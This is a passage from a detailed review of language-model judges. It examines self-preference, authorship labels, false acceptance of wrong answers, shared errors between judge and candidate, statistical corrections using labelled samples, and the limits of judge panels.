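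The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better. The more accurately a version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. This is better evidence than an ordinary correlation between models, because the researchers changed the models' ability to recognise their own summaries and then observed a change in preference.

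The experiment still leaves some doubt about what the training taught. In both tasks, the model could be choosing between its own summary and another. A model trained to pick its own summary when asked which it wrote might keep picking it when asked which is better. The training could also have made the model more sensitive to its usual phrasing, which is a form of familiarity. The experiment shows that recognition *can* increase self-preference, but not that it causes self-preference in models without this training. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary test with control answers, GPT-4 voted for other models' losing summaries more often than for its own.

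Pombal and colleagues looked for the same connection in rubric grading, without changing the judges. They asked each of the nine open-weight judges whether it had written each output, then split the judge's own outputs by its answer.

| Self-preference ratio | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the judge claimed its output | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) |
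| When it did not | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |

On LiveCodeBench, the judges were lenient toward failed programs that they labelled as their own and strict toward the others. Pombal and colleagues take this as support for the recognition hypothesis.

But a judge may claim a program as its own because the program looks right. Suppose that half of all failed programs look right, and that a judge passes 60% of those and 20% of the rest, whoever wrote them. It then passes 40% of other models' failed programs. If it claims exactly those of its own programs that look right, its ratio will be 60/40 = 1.5 for the programs it claims and 20/40 = 0.5 for those it doesn't. These ratios resemble the LiveCodeBench result, even though this judge can't recognise its own programs and doesn't favour them.

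A judge could likewise claim to have written whatever it finds familiar. One test would be to compare the programs it correctly claimed with other models' programs that it wrongly claimed. If it passed both just as readily, actual authorship would not explain the preference. The judge might still favour programs because it believed it had written them. Testing that requires changing the belief while keeping the program the same.

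### Changing the style and the training data

The perplexity studies all sorted or adjusted existing answers, so they can show only correlations. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues instead had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous, and compared the judges' DBG scores before and after. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold judges for this test.

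When the base versions of Llama 3.1 70B and 8B each judged their own answers against the other's, rewriting the answers in the attractive style reduced the larger model's DBG score from 3.3 points to 1.4 and the smaller model's from 18.7 to 7.2. Both hypotheses predict these drops, because the rewriting removes phrasing that a judge might find familiar or recognise.

The scores could also have fallen simply because a strong model's rewriting improved the prose of a base model, which has had no training in answering requests. If the 8B model votes for itself 40% of the time whatever it reads, and the rewriting raises its win rate with the gold judges from 21% to 33%, its DBG score falls from 19 points to 7 without any change in how it votes. Chen, Wang and colleagues provide evidence that the rewriting changed the meaning of the answers little, but gold judges may reward better prose as well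 as better content.

They also tested whether preference training causes self-preference. If it did, a trained model should show more self-preference than its base version. The trained version of Llama 3.1 8B showed less, with a DBG score of 0.2 points compared with 25.6 for the base version. Self-preference therefore doesn't seem to depend on preference training. However, the base version may just have been a poor judge, which can also produce a high DBG score.

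In another experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same data, and self-preference fell in both. Familiarity could explain this, since models trained on the same answers learn to write more alike, so each model's answers should be nearly as predictable to the other model as to itself. But more similar answers also give a judge less basis for any preference, including one based on recognition of its own writing.

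Their last analysis found that judges comparing two answers gave more attention to their own. *Attention* is the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier parts of a text as it processes later ones. This finding doesn't show that attention caused the preference. A model may attend more to an answer because it is about to choose it, or because the answer contains more material relevant to the question.

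None of these experiments changed predictability alone. Awuni and colleagues say that a direct test would change it while keeping answer quality the same. For example, researchers could replace words in a judge's own answer with equally good synonyms until the answer was no more familiar to the judge than its rival's. If the judge's preference for its own answer disappeared, familiarity would be the likely cause. They would also have to check whether the judge could still recognise the answer, or the result would fit both hypotheses again.

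### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Chae and colleagues found almost no self-preference in ten judges when sets of story ingredients were unlabelled. They then told the same judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false.

They left model names out of the labels because a model's reputation can affect its scores. Saraf and colleagues had found that the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them.

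For each judge, Chae and colleagues selected 40 pairs of sets. Each pair had one set chosen by the judge and one chosen by another model, and the judge had given the two almost equal scores when they were unlabelled. The judge then scored every set three times under each label, on the same seven-point scale. This table gives the average scores.

| Who chose the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
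|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Sets scored about 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as the judge's own, regardless of whether the label was true. All ten judges favoured sets labelled as their own. Because each set was the same under both labels, neither familiarity nor quality can explain the gap.

The judges' earlier scores without labels show how each label changed their marks.

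| Judge | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Average of all ten | +0.15 | −0.28 |

On average, about two thirds of the gap came from lower scores for sets attributed to another model. Six of the ten judges raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the others. The study had no neutral label, so some of these changes may be due to adding a sentence about authorship to the prompt. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label.

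Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals written by the ten models. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The effect on its score for expected effectiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

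Chae and colleagues think their results support recognition more than familiarity. Each model had a distinctive way of choosing ingredients, and a simple classifier could identify which model had chosen a set of ingredients 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They argue that a judge's own choices should therefore have been the most familiar to it, yet the judge didn't favour those choices when they were unlabelled.

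That is weak evidence against the perplexity hypothesis, because the sets contained none of the judges' own phrasing and the researchers didn't measure each judge's perplexity on them.

The labels show how a judge behaves when it is given information about authorship, which most grading setups don't provide. They don't show that judges recognise unlabelled prose. The effect is most relevant where a system reveals the author, for example by asking a model to criticise and revise its own draft. With unlabelled answers, recognition could have the same effect only if the judge inferred the authorship from the text and used that inference in its verdict.

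## Estimating accuracy without an answer key

People often use a judge to estimate the share of a candidate's answers that are correct. Fluency bias, self-preference and family preference all distort that estimate by changing how often the judge passes right or wrong answers.

### Two rates behind every score

Suppose a candidate answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A judge with no answer key passes 95% of the correct answers, which makes 570, and half of the 400 wrong ones, which makes 200. It therefore reports an accuracy of 77% when the truth is 60%. In general,

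*q* = *T* × *a* + *F* × (1 − *a*)

Here *q* is the judged accuracy, *a* is the true accuracy, *T* is the judge's true acceptance rate and *F* is its false acceptance rate. Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the error in the score:

*q* − *a* = *F* × (1 − *a*) − (1 − *T*) × *a*

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts correct answers that fail. Roytburg and colleagues similarly separate unearned credit from unrecognised merit.

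Someone who has only the judge's verdicts knows only *q* in the equation. A score of 77% also fits a candidate that is right 75% of the time and a judge that passes 23% of wrong answers, because 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.25 = 0.77. Even if *T* is known to be 0.95, any true accuracy from 0 to 81% could produce that score, depending on *F*. Grading more questions doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of *q* more precise.

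A high false acceptance rate also shrinks the differences between candidates' scores. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes judges that recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. With *T* at 0.96 and *F* at 0.75, a candidate that is right 90% of the time scores 93.9%, and one that is right half the time scores 85.5%. The judge's verdicts on the first candidate would be 88.9% accurate, but only because that candidate gave few wrong answers.

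In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judges rated single answers without a reference, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale.

### How the better model can rank lower

If a judge had the same *T* and *F* for every candidate, its ranking would still be right. The gap between two judged accuracies would be the true gap multiplied by (*T* − *F*), which is smaller but has the same sign as long as *T* is larger than *F*. The order can change when *F* differs between candidates:

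| | True accuracy | *T* | *F* | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.5700 + 0.2000 = 0.7700 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.6175 + 0.1050 = 0.7225 |

Model B is five points better than model A, but the judge scores it almost five points lower. A difference in *F* smaller than 20 points can also reverse the ranking. If *F* is 0.30 for B, the judge scores A higher once A's *F* exceeds about 0.38.

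Fluent prose could cause this if A presents its wrong answers in confident, well-organised paragraphs and B states its wrong answers plainly. Family preference could do the same if A and the judge belong to the same model family. Either bias might also raise *T* for A, but a judge that already passes 95% of correct answers can't pass many more.

*F* can also differ between candidates for reasons other than bias. Some candidates' mistakes are subtler and harder for any judge to catch, as GPT-5's were in Pombal and colleagues' programming test. The ranking is wrong whether or not bias caused the difference.

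### Solar-cell questions with computed answers

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured both rates on 755 questions about solar cells made from perovskite crystals. Some questions ask for a number from a single paper, and others for a median, a count or a trend across many papers. A program computed the answer key from 45,441 records of experimental devices.

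Six question-answering systems wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. All six used Qwen3-14B but differed in how they got information. One answered without looking anything up, and four searched the text of papers. The sixth searched the text and also queried the device records in SQL, a language for searching databases.

Three judges then graded the answers in three conditions: with the key, with the material the system had retrieved, and with only the question and answer.

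| Judge | Extra information | Correct answers passed (*T*) | Wrong answers passed (*F*) | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 97.7% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 66.8% | 8.9% | 20.8% |
| | None | 69.3% | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 83.4% | 10.3% | 25.2% |
| | Retrieved material | 59.1% | 30.1% | 36.0% |
| | None | 58.9% | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 92.7% | 17.0% | 32.5% |
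| | Retrieved material | 55.5% | 25.6% | 31.7% |
| | None | 77.6% | 58.0% | 62.1% |

With no extra information, Qwen3-14B's grades implied an accuracy of 48.4%, more than twice the true 20.4%. The formula gives the same result: 0.589 × 0.204 + 0.457 × 0.796 = 0.484. Because about four out of five answers were wrong, the false acceptance rate had the largest effect on the estimate. Even with the answer key, Qwen3-14B's grades overstated accuracy by about five points, although it failed 16.6% of the correct answers and passed only 10.3% of the wrong ones.

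A judged accuracy can also be close to the truth because errors happen to cancel. With the retrieved material, Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts gave an accuracy of 20.8%, which was almost exactly right. But it had marked a third of the correct answers wrong, which lowered the figure by 6.8 points, and marked enough wrong answers correct to raise it by 7.1. Qwen3-8B's verdicts gave nearly the same accuracy with the answer key as with the retrieved material, but their agreement with the true verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.62 with the key and 0.25 with the retrieved material.

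The retrieved material barely helped Claude, raising its kappa from 0.557 to 0.576. Web search helped Badshah and colleagues' judges far more. A single web page can answer a question such as who sang a theme song, but a judge in the solar-cell study saw only eight passages, too few to establish a median over hundreds of papers.

Claude also did poorly on questions about a single paper, passing 35.0% of the wrong answers with no extra information and 30.0% with the passages. A paper may report efficiencies for its best cell and several comparison cells, so an answer that gives the wrong cell's efficiency still matches a number in the text.

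### Which system came first

The system that answered from memory had a true accuracy of 4.2%, the lowest of the six, but both Qwen judges ranked it first when they had no extra information. Qwen3-14B passed 67.9% of the system's wrong answers, so it must have scored the system at 65% or higher.

The six systems form 15 pairs. Han and colleagues' rank correlations imply that Qwen3-14B ordered eight pairs correctly and Qwen3-8B nine, while guessing would get seven or eight right. Claude ordered 13 correctly without extra information and all 15 with the answer key.

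Claude's false acceptance rate also differed greatly between candidates. Without extra information, it passed 46.6% of the wrong answers from the SQL system, compared with about 7% of those from the other five systems together. It therefore estimated the SQL system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. This didn't change the winner, because the SQL system was the best by a wide margin, but an overestimate of that size could have changed it if another system had been ten points ahead.

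Some of the SQL system's queries had small bugs, such as calculating a mean when the question asked for a median, but the resulting answers read like any other precise finding. When Claude could see the queries and their results, it caught more of these mistakes but still passed 26.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.8% when it had the answer key.

Self-preference may have contributed to Qwen3-14B's results, since that model wrote every answer it graded. But Qwen3-8B wrote none of the answers and passed even more of the wrong ones, so a weak judge can evidently pass this many wrong answers without grading its own work. A preference for answers from its own model family might still have played a part. The study can't separate these causes because its only judge from another family was also much stronger.

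Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, also found that judges gave too much credit to wrong answers, in experiments across three languages. Adding the reference answer to the prompt changed up to 85% of a judge's decisions in the most extreme case. On a subset of answers that people had also graded, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts.

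### Mistakes that the judge and the candidate share

Qwen3-14B may have overrated the system that answered from memory because it relied on the same memory when grading and so shared the system's mistakes. The same may have happened when GPT-5 graded its own failed programs.

Suppose a judge answers each question itself and passes the candidate's answer if the two match. The judge gets 80% of questions right and the candidate gets 60%. The candidate's judged accuracy is then the share of questions that both get right, plus the share on which both give the same wrong answer.

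| | Independent mistakes | Candidate misses everything the judge misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Both wrong | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Joint errors that match | 50% | 90% |
| Judged accuracy | 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52 | 0.60 + 0.18 = 0.78 |
| *T* | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| *F* | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The candidate's true accuracy is 60% in both columns, and the judge's own accuracy on the questions is also the same in both. But the score the judge gives the candidate is eight points too low in one column and 18 points too high in the other. We therefore can't use a judge's own accuracy to decide how far to trust its grades for a particular candidate.

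Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, a different team from the Chen and Wei who studied self-preference, turn this kind of judge into a formal model. Let *c* be the judge's chance of solving a question and *k* the number of possible answers. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the candidate's and spread evenly over the wrong options, then

*T* = *c* and *F* = (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1)

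With four options and *c* = 0.8, *F* is only 0.067. If *c* falls to 0.25, both rates are 0.25, and the judge's verdict gives no information about whether an answer is right. The grades from this kind of judge are therefore useful only if it does better than guessing.

A judge can do better than guessing and still grade badly if it shares the candidate's mistakes. For example, a judge that solves 40% of four-option questions is well above the 25% expected by chance, but if it agrees with 45% of the candidate's wrong answers, it will pass wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

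The model covers only questions with a single correct answer, graded without a rubric or outside evidence, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A judge that couldn't derive a formula might still notice that its units are wrong. Within that scope, Chen and colleagues found that judges were no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones in research mathematics, where their own ability was close to guessing. The judges did usefully better on factual questions and graduate-level science.

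In free text, two independent mistakes rarely coincide, so the model predicts an *F* close to zero. But Qwen3-14B's rate on the solar-cell questions was 45.7%. Either its mistakes very often matched those in the answers, or it wasn't solving the questions. The second is more plausible for questions about medians and trends, since no model could work those out from memory. The judge may have just passed whatever sounded reasonable, which would make it very susceptible to fluency bias.

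### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

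Pairs of models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than other pairs did, by about 2 points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even across companies. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

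The researchers then used strong models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In some cases, they greatly inflated the scores of models from their own provider.

The made-up example below shows why the direction changes. The judge is right 80% of the time, and when it and a candidate are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

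| | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 5% |
| Wrong answers passed | 9% | 3% |
| Right answers failed because the judge was wrong | 5% | 15% |
| Judged accuracy | 64% | 78% |

The stronger candidate makes few mistakes that the judge could share, but it often loses credit for correct answers to questions that the judge gets wrong. Its lead shrinks from 30 points to 14. This is a particular problem for anyone testing a new model that may be better than every available judge.

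Kim and colleagues compared only which options the models chose. The judges never read the candidates' answers, so prose style could not have affected the result. Shared mistakes alone were enough to produce what looks like a preference for models from the same family. Reading a candidate's explanation might lead a judge to correct its own mistake or to make a new one. The researchers recommend calibrating each judge-candidate pair on questions with known answers.

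### What a judge does with a key

When a question has only one acceptable answer, giving the judge that answer makes it much more accurate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this on 500 pairs, averaging the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. The average was 64.5% for a judge with neither a reference answer nor relevant knowledge, 85.2% with the knowledge, and 91.9% with the reference instead. Part of the last result comes from simple matching, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

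High agreement with people in recent studies often comes from the easier task of grading with an answer key. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know both versions of a fact on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with human graders on 90% to 93% of the answers from four leading models, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88. But it was given both accepted answers and told to use no outside knowledge. These figures show that it can recognise a stated fact in different words, but they are little evidence of how well it would grade without the key.

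Even there, the judge marked answers complete slightly more often than the human graders did, by 0.9 to 2.0 points for each of the four models. The difference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol's own answers, but it exceeded the average for the other three models by less than one point, which is too little to read as self-preference. *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in many languages, also gave its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correct answers and found it about as accurate on its own answers as on other models'.

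An answer key doesn't help if the judge overrides it. When Lee and colleagues gave judges false keys, many of the judges overrode them. Accuracy dropped most when the candidate's answer matched the false key, because the judges rejected the answer anyway. The problem almost disappeared when the false key matched the judge's own wrong answer.

The conflict was also worse for settled facts than for fast-changing ones, presumably because the judges were more confident about the settled facts. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the key reduced its accuracy loss on science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points when the false answers were random, but reduced it when they were plausible.

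Judges may follow a false reference much more readily when they have no strong belief about the answer. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) had judges check the values that a model passes to a software tool, such as a date for a flight search. The right value depends on what has happened so far in the task, so general knowledge is little help. Changing the reference to a wrong value cut acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks and raised acceptance of wrong ones by 20 to 58. An error in an answer key can therefore make the grades wrong.

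Answer keys can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with reference answers wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. A match with the key was good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. For 26 correct answers missing from the references, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

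Essays and summaries are harder still, because a reference is only one of many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found signs that a model summary led a judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was clearly larger than chance under only one of two scoring rules.

### Correcting the score with a labelled sample

If the two rates are known, the formula for judged accuracy can be turned round:

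*a* = (*q* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To find the rates, an evaluator has people or a program label a sample of each candidate's answers as right or wrong, then counts how many of each kind the judge passes.

Correcting each model's score with that model's own rates gives (0.77 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.60 for model A and (0.7225 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.65 for model B. Both are correct, and B is ahead again. If the evaluator instead labels some answers from each model, pools them and applies an average *F* of 0.40 to both models, A gets about 0.67 and B about 0.59. A is still wrongly ahead, by a wider gap than before the correction.

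The solar-cell results contain a more extreme case. Claude Opus 5.5, grading without extra information, passed 69.3% of correct answers and 11.1% of wrong ones across all six systems. It passed 66.4% of the SQL system's answers, so correcting with the pooled rates gives an estimated accuracy of (0.664 − 0.111) / (0.693 − 0.111) = 0.95. The true accuracy was 52.6%, so the correction would have increased the error from about 14 percentage points to about 42.

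Chen and colleagues point out another reason why rates from one candidate may not carry over to the next. A judge can appear to tell right from wrong by reacting only to how hard a question looks. Suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 10 of 100 hard ones. A judge that passes every answer to an easy question and fails every answer to a hard one will have a *T* of 0.90 and an *F* of 0.10. These rates are excellent, even though the judge never read an answer. It would also give the next candidate 50%, however good or bad that candidate was.

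Chen and colleagues test for this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The judge in the example would pass both or fail both, so it would do no better than chance.

### How many labels are enough

Rates estimated from a labelled sample have sampling error. Suppose an evaluator labels 200 of model A's answers and finds 120 right and 80 wrong. The judge passes 114 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, which gives the correct rates, *T* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.50. But with only 80 wrong answers, the 95% interval for *F* runs from about 0.39 to 0.61. The correction also divides by *T* − *F*, here 0.45, which more than doubles any error in *q*.

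The labels alone also give an estimate of 60% (120 of 200). The table compares the two approaches with a third, assuming the judge has also graded 10,000 unlabelled answers from model A.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the labels and ignore the judge | 60% | ±6.8 |
| (*q* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*) | 60% | ±11.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±6.3 |

The correction does worst because it uses the labels only to find *T* and *F*, and ignores that 120 of the 200 answers were right. It is more useful when the labelled sample has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the full set. For example, an evaluator might label equal numbers of each to measure both rates well. Counting the right answers in that sample would give 50% whatever the candidate's accuracy was, but the correction could still use the two rates.

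*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. For an accuracy estimate, its simplest form is

estimate = judged accuracy on the unlabelled answers + average of (label − verdict) on the labelled answers

A label is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a verdict is 1 if the judge passes the answer and 0 if the judge fails it. Of model A's 200 labelled answers, 120 were right and the judge passed 154, so the average of label minus verdict is (120 − 154)/200 = −0.17. Adding that to the judged accuracy of 0.77 gives 0.60.

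The labels remove the judge's average bias, and the unlabelled answers reduce the random error. This works whatever the cause of the judge's errors, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of the same candidate's answers to the same kind of question.

The more often the judge is right about individual answers, the more it helps. With model A, the judge reduces the margin only from 6.8 points to 6.3. A judge with a *T* of 0.97 and an *F* of 0.05 would reduce it to about 2.9 points, which is as precise as labelling about 1,100 answers by hand.

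By the same calculation, the verdicts Claude gave on the solar-cell answers without extra information would have reduced the number of labels needed by only about 7%. Claude judged 84.9% of the answers correctly, but a judge that marked every answer incorrect would have been right on 79.6% of them. Using Qwen3-14B's verdicts would have made the margin about one and a half times as wide as using no judge. A refinement of the method avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are poor, and no weight if they are useless.

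Confirming a small difference between candidates still takes many labels. Measuring the five-point gap between models A and B from labels alone, with a margin of error no larger than the gap, would take about 720 labelled answers from each model if they answered different questions. Giving both models the same questions would usually reduce that number, because some questions are hard for both.

All these methods assume the labels are correct. If the labelers also prefer confident prose, they will accept some of the same fluent but wrong answers as the judge, and the correction will not remove those errors from the score. Experts can also disagree, as the Thai bar examiners did, so the correction may depend on who does the labeling.

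## Tests of panels, peer ranking and other corrections

If no single judge is reliable, one remedy is to combine the verdicts of several. Suppose five judges from different companies score a candidate, and the one from the candidate's own family adds 10 undeserved points. The average rises by only 2 points. In a majority vote between two answers, the biased judge decides the result only when the other four split evenly. Opposite biases can also cancel, as when one judge favours long answers and another favours short ones.

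Averaging judges' scores does not remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge adds 10 points for headings and a confident tone, the average is 10 points too high regardless of the panel's size. A panel should therefore reduce self-preference more than fluency bias, because self-preference pulls each judge toward a different candidate, while fluency bias may pull them all toward the same one.

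### How many votes nine judges are worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine judges overlap. The judges came from seven model families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

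For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every pair it got wrong and a 0 for every pair it got right, then calculated the correlation between every two judges' records. The average correlation was 0.391.

If *k* judges make independent errors, each with variance *v*, the average of their errors has variance *v*/*k*. If the errors correlate at *r*, the variance of the average is *v* × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, which is larger. A panel of independent judges would have the same variance if its size were

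effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *k* = 9 and *r* = 0.391, the panel is worth 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. The nine judges would be worth nine votes if their errors were independent, and one if their errors were identical. Adding more judges of the same sort hardly helps. Five are worth 1.96 votes on average, and a panel of any size can't exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

Effective votes describe how much the panel's errors vary, not how often its majority is right. On this task the majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time.

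The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, almost the same as the whole panel. On three other test sets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But finding the best judge requires an answer key, and someone without one might pick any of the nine. The nine averaged 67.5% on the first set, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If judges with these error rates made errors independently, they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one pair. But some of the 51 may not be real errors. In 22 of them, no label won half of the human votes, so the judges may have chosen a reasonable reading that was slightly less popular. Such cases also raise the measured correlation, because they count as errors for every judge.

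Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where the judges chose between two answers and the better one was already known, it was worth 1.99.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. Judges from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.389 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude and Gemini. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's equivalent number of independent votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

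Better ways of combining the votes added little. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across all four test sets, the reliable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

### Committees and self-preference

The sentence task had no answers written by the judges, so it can't show whether a panel cancels self-preference. Pombal and colleagues tested this with a committee of five judges, one from each model family in their study. The committee decided each criterion by majority vote. They compared each member's self-preference ratio when judging alone with the committee's ratio for that member's answers. A ratio above 1 means extra leniency toward those answers.

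| Committee member | IFEval, alone → committee | LiveCodeBench, alone → committee |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 → 1.08 | 1.03 → 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 → 0.97 | 1.34 → 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 → 1.19 | 0.83 → 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 → 1.10 | 20.15 → 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 1.78 → 1.29 |

On IFEval, none of the changes was clearly different from zero. On LiveCodeBench, four of the five ratios fell significantly, and GPT-5's fell by far the most. But the committee was still far from neutral, passing GPT-5's failed tests four times as often as those of other models.

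GPT-5 has only one vote of five, so at least two other judges must have made the same mistake each time the committee wrongly passed one of its programs. Much of the 4.18 ratio may therefore reflect how hard GPT-5's mistakes are to spot. The ratios of 0.41 and 0.48 could be low because Gemma's and Llama's failures were unusually obvious. Pombal and colleagues count these as reductions in self-preference, but Gemma's ratio was almost exactly 1 before the vote and much further from 1 after it.

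The judges also shared errors, and a majority vote can't remove an error that most of the judges make. Any verdict of "passed" is a mistake on criteria that every model's answer had failed, and the five judges agreed on which of these answers to pass more often than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.308 on IFEval and 0.154 on LiveCodeBench.

Pombal and colleagues' regression doesn't show why voting by committee helped. They say the main reason was the inclusion of accurate judges, followed by a mix of model families, and they base this on all 2,497 possible committees of two to six judges. But the regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, which involves no voting. Contrary to their claim, it also found that committees with more accurate members had higher average self-preference, presumably in part because GPT-5 was both very accurate and very partial.

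The committee was at least as accurate as its members on IFEval, and it is one of the few corrections that researchers have checked against known outcomes as well as a bias score. Self-preference also fell when the researchers dropped criteria on which the judges often disagreed, though that leaves the hardest questions ungraded.

### Models that grade one another

Some systems use no human labels. In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a pool of models writes the questions, answers them and grades the answers. The aim is to rank models for a specialised task that has no trustworthy benchmark, such as checking drug interactions.

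To test the grading, Apartsin and Aperstein used 191 existing science questions with known answers. Three models answered each question, and a panel of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the 573 answers. Across individual answers, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with correctness. The panel also ranked the three models in the right order, but a random ordering would be right one time in six.

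The result is not evidence in favour of panels, because the three judges gave identical labels and each alone would have reached 0.86. The researchers don't print the prompt they gave the judges, so it is unclear whether it included the reference answers. The questions were also easy for the candidates, which answered between 83% and 97% of them correctly.

A second check used thirteen models and is better evidence for combining judges. Ranking the models by the simple average of the judges' scores gave a correlation of 0.88 with their true ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein raised this to 0.95 by giving more weight to questions on which the models' scores differed widely, and to judges that tended to agree with the rest of the panel. When they added a judge that scored at random, its weight fell to zero and the ranking did not change.

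Weighting by agreement can fail when most judges share the same error. When the researchers set five judges with the same systematic error against four good ones, the five formed the consensus and the ranking reversed. Apartsin and Aperstein use judges from different companies to prevent this, but Kohli's results suggest that this safeguard is weak.

Panels did less well on summaries and code. Over 900 answers, individual judges' scores correlated with measures of similarity to a reference text at between −0.04 and 0.31. The panel's plain average reached 0.238 and its weighted average 0.246. A panel therefore protects against choosing the worst judge, but here it did worse than the best one. Similarity to a reference is a poor measure of quality, so even an excellent judge might have shown a low correlation.

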